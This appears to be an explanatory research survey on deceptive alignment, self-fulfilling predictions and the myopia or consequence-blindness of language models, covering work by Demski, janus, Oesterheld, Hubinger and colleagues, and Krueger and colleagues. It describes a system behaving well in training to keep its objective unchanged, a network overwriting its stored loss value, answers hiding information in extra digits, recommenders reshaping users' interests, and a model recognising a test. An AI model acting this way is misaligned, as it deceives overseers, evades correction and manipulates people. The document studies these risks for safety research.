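They worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which the system behaves well in training so that training will leave its objective unchanged. Suppose training rewards a robot for going to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it to go to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three.

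For this to happen, the system needs an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must also know that training is selecting it and roughly what for, and expect the threat of modification to end. The experiments on rhymes, articles and code did not test for any of these conditions. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models did have an aim that applied across conversations, but they had deliberately given it that aim.

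### Forecasts that cause what they predict

*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that makes itself true. For example, if a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. Checking the forecast against the outcome would not reveal the problem, because the forecast was correct.

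Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about people who disagree over how a very powerful prediction machine will behave. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if people heard them, so the machine would somehow have to choose one. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what actually happened. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expects. Demski has said he does not confidently endorse any character's view, and that the ending partly implies none of them was right.

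Publishing a forecast that a bank will fail can make the failure more likely. Let p be the published probability of failure, and f(p) the real probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if p = f(p). Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if the forecast is below 50%, and a 98% chance if it is above. Forecasts of 30% and 98% are then both accurate, but the average log loss is 0.61 for the first and 0.10 for the second, because near-certain events are easier to predict. A system that compared all possible forecasts and picked the one with the lowest loss would publish 98%, making the bank's failure almost certain.

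Ordinary training moves a forecast towards what happened, rather than comparing forecasts this way. If a forecaster starts by giving banks a 40% chance of failing, they fail 30% of the time, and the forecast moves down to 30% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, the forecast moves up to 98%, so training can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast, but only because of where it started. If a forecast instead prevents what it predicts, as when a warning of crowds keeps people away, there may be no accurate forecast, and the forecast could keep moving up and down during training.

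If f changes smoothly, the expected loss is L(p) = −f(p) log p − (1 − f(p)) log(1 − p), and its slope has two parts:

dL/dp = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) log((1 − p)/p).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how much the forecast changes the loss by influencing the event. Training that treats each observed outcome as given uses only the first.

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) similarly distinguishes a legitimate channel, through which a network lowers its loss by predicting better, from an illegitimate one, through which it lowers its loss by changing the data. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Training penalises the parts of the network responsible for the worse answer. When the network gets the later question right, training strengthens the parts that answered it, which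 need not be the parts that made it easy. The manipulation therefore tends to die out unless the same parts do both. Demski presents this as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it.

A predictor can shape what people do even without any incentive to. Demski describes someone who keeps asking a machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions push them further in the same direction.

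### Why fixed text gives no credit for influence

When a language model learns from existing text, what it does at one token could in principle lower its loss at a later token in two ways. The activations at the earlier token could help with the later prediction, as in pre-caching, or the model's output there could change the text that follows and make it easier to predict.

The second way is impossible when the text is fixed. Under teacher forcing, the model reads the existing text whatever it predicted, so its output cannot change the rest of the passage.

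Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous author janus. He imagines a model that reads x, predicts a first answer z₁, and then predicts a second answer z₂ after seeing the correct z₁. One component, f, interprets x for both predictions, while g₁ produces the first answer and g₂ produces the second. Training improves f for both tasks, so if f has limited capacity, training may reduce accuracy on z₁ to improve accuracy on z₂.

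But training does not reward g₁ for helping with z₂. Suppose z₂ is trivial whenever z₁ is 0 and difficult whenever z₁ is 1. Training does not push g₁ to predict 0 more often than it occurs in the data. It also does not push g₁ to pass information to g₂ in its answer. If x is 10 and the task is to give the 10th and 11th Fibonacci numbers, g₁ could in theory write 55.0000000000034, hiding the 9th number, 34, in the decimals so that g₂ could add 55 and 34. But g₂ always sees the correct answer, 55, rather than g₁'s output, so the extra digits would not help g₂, and training would penalise g₁ for them.

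The essay itself distinguishes three meanings of "myopic", which people often confuse.

| Kind of myopia | A model with it would not | Does next-token training on fixed text produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Consider what comes later | No, because thinking ahead can improve the present prediction |
| Predictive | Give up accuracy now for accuracy later | No, because gradients flow back through attention |
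| Consequence-blindness | Choose an output for its effects | Yes, in theory |

Wu and colleagues' experiments concern predictive myopia, since their myopic training removed the gradients that reward pre-caching. The essay mentions similar informal experiments on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, in which myopic training also hurt larger models more, but it gives no figures. Concerns about manipulation are mainly about whether a model is consequence-blind, so evidence of pre-caching does not show that a model chooses its outputs to influence anything.

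Planning a rhyme is also compatible with consequence-blindness, since a network could learn it just by predicting how other people's lines end. In Oesterheld's example, a model that chose words for their effects would write 0 more often than the training data warrant, because this makes the next answer easy to predict. Researchers could look for this by comparing a model's own choices with the frequencies in its training text. They would have to sample from its probabilities, since always taking the most likely token favours predictable text whatever the model's aims.

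### Is a predictor safe if it is consequence-blind?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several things a powerful language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They focus on another possibility, that it is a predictive model of the world. On this view, the data collection process works like a camera, and the model predicts what the camera will show.

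They assume that such a model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. It would therefore never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it is "predicting an agent that would do that". They expect such a model to be easier to obtain than one with another goal because prediction is a simple objective, but they do not claim that training guarantees it.

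The exception matters because a predictor can output the words of an author who does want to influence people. In "Simulators" (2022), janus argued that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with many different goals, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* largely agrees. If someone asks for a research report from several years in the future, the model might infer that a dangerous AI will be writing most such reports by then, and write what that AI would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes choosing prompts that lead the model to predict trustworthy humans instead.

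*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes this as the difference between a simulator and the characters it simulates. A consequence-blind model that predicts a power-seeking character will write power-seeking actions, but they serve the character's goals, not the model's. A manipulative letter written this way may still manipulate its reader. To predict such a letter well, a model might have to represent where the argument is heading and choose the early sentences to fit, much as Haiku chose "like" to fit "rabbit". Researchers who found that plan inside the model would still not know whether it was the model's own or only the predicted author's.

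One comment on *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* questions whether anyone really believes that GPT-style models are "purely myopic".

A stronger objection is that the fixed-text argument describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the model learns. A model that predicts well because it is waiting for a chance to pursue another goal has the same loss as one that simply predicts well. Demski says his argument does not rule out inner optimisers, because once one exists, most of the gradient might go into improving it.

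In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai describes a network whose objective is to make the stored value of its loss as small as possible. It would answer questions accurately until it had learned enough about its computer to overwrite that value. Another commenter thinks this unlikely, because such an objective requires a detailed model of the computer and training would find simpler objectives first. Dai replies that, with varied enough data and enough computing power, training might eventually move past the simpler objectives because they would perform worse. Neither commenter had an experiment to settle the question.

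### When a model's output becomes its data

Reinforcement learning removes the protection that fixed text provides, because it scores a whole answer and so gives an early token credit for everything that follows. If a person gives the score, that credit includes the answer's effect on the person, so a model could raise its score by giving better answers or by making the person easier to please. Developers trained the goal-directed AI agents of 2026 on outcomes as well as text, so even if such an agent clearly manipulated its surroundings, that would be weak evidence about what pure prediction teaches.

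Training a model on text it wrote earlier is a less clear case. If the developers treat this text like any other training data, each update still takes the words as fixed and doesn't reward a token for making a later one easier to predict. In Oesterheld's example, training gives f an incentive to make g₁ produce something useful for the second task only if g₂ has to work with the model's own first answer and the gradient flows back through that answer.

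Even so, the data now depend on the model, which creates the same problem as the intern's forecasts, where more than one could be accurate. Suppose a model infers that it is reading text by a model like itself. The best prediction of the next word is whatever it would write, so any of several words could be correct as long as the model predicts it consistently. janus says it is unclear what a model should output here.

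The essay also claims that larger models often realise they are generating text, because their own output drifts away from the training data. One reader doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration in models that had not been told what they were. Another said they had seen it but could not share the outputs. The problem may arise even without detailed self-knowledge. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself. If it believed that forecasts from a certain machine usually come true, it might take them into account without recognising that the machine was itself.

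A model can also learn from text that earlier models influenced, such as web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help. Training still doesn't reward either model for influencing this text, because the new model's predictions can't change it and the earlier model's training is over. But developers' choices could reward that influence. If they kept releasing whichever version best predicted newly collected text, and each version had influenced that text, they would favour versions that made people's writing more predictable.

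### Experiments on the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection, among other things, on very small systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour. Some of these changes are desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if causing the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm still does not learn to cause it.

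In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The loss is squared error, so predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting slightly above 0.5 raises the average loss on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. It also removes the next step's loss on the first number, which equals that number's variance. Predicting above 0.5 therefore lowers the total loss if the variance is above about 0.25.

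The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more at the current step, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation is evidence that it has learned to follow the long-term incentive.

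Learners trained with ordinary gradient training passed both tests and almost never made the sacrifice. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the reward had not changed. Learners that happened to sacrifice a little accuracy did better over time, so population-based training copied them.

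Population-based training also produced failures when it compared learners after every step, so selection over longer periods was not the only cause. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so its present reward tends to be higher. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with no outer process and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeats its previous move, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defecting, which gives −0.5. It can therefore appear to be optimizing for future rewards when it is only treating a correlation as an effect.

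As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its sacrifice. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though the cooperation rate still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

They also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Showing a user an article increases their interest in its topic, and users become more or less loyal depending on whether they like what they see. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the audience faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Moving learners between environments did not help here.

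Recommendations change users in this simulation by design, so it is not evidence about how often this happens on real platforms. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and below that it caused less. But the tests show that a system's incentives depend on the whole training procedure, so a developer who checks only the loss function could miss them.

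### Trying the test on a language model

Krueger and colleagues consider the incentive to shape the world absent when a model is trained to predict the next token of fixed text. A follow-up post from November 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes using the prisoner's dilemma to test whether the resulting models are consequence-blind, but reports no results.

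The difficulty is telling a language model what its goal is. One option is to explain the game in a prompt, but then a failure could depend on the wording. The other is to fine-tune the model on the game with rewards for the present step only. The post says a model that still learned to cooperate would be fairly strong evidence of a malign system, and recommends extreme caution, such as not deploying it.

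This conclusion seems too strong, because the original Q-learning experiment produced the same failure in a system with no language ability and no goals from earlier training. Researchers would at least need to run the same fine-tuning on a network with random parameters. If both networks cooperated, the cause would probably be the fine-tuning method.

The post also warns that a malign model might recognise the test, especially since the original paper is probably in its training data. It suggests using more complex environments that would be harder to recognise.

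In reply, a reader pointed out that a language model might cooperate because it was imitating a person who plans ahead, and saw no way to tell such imitation apart from the model's own behaviour. Human writing contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, which often recommend cooperating. Another commenter suggested testing the model in an invented language so unlike its training data that it could not simply imitate.
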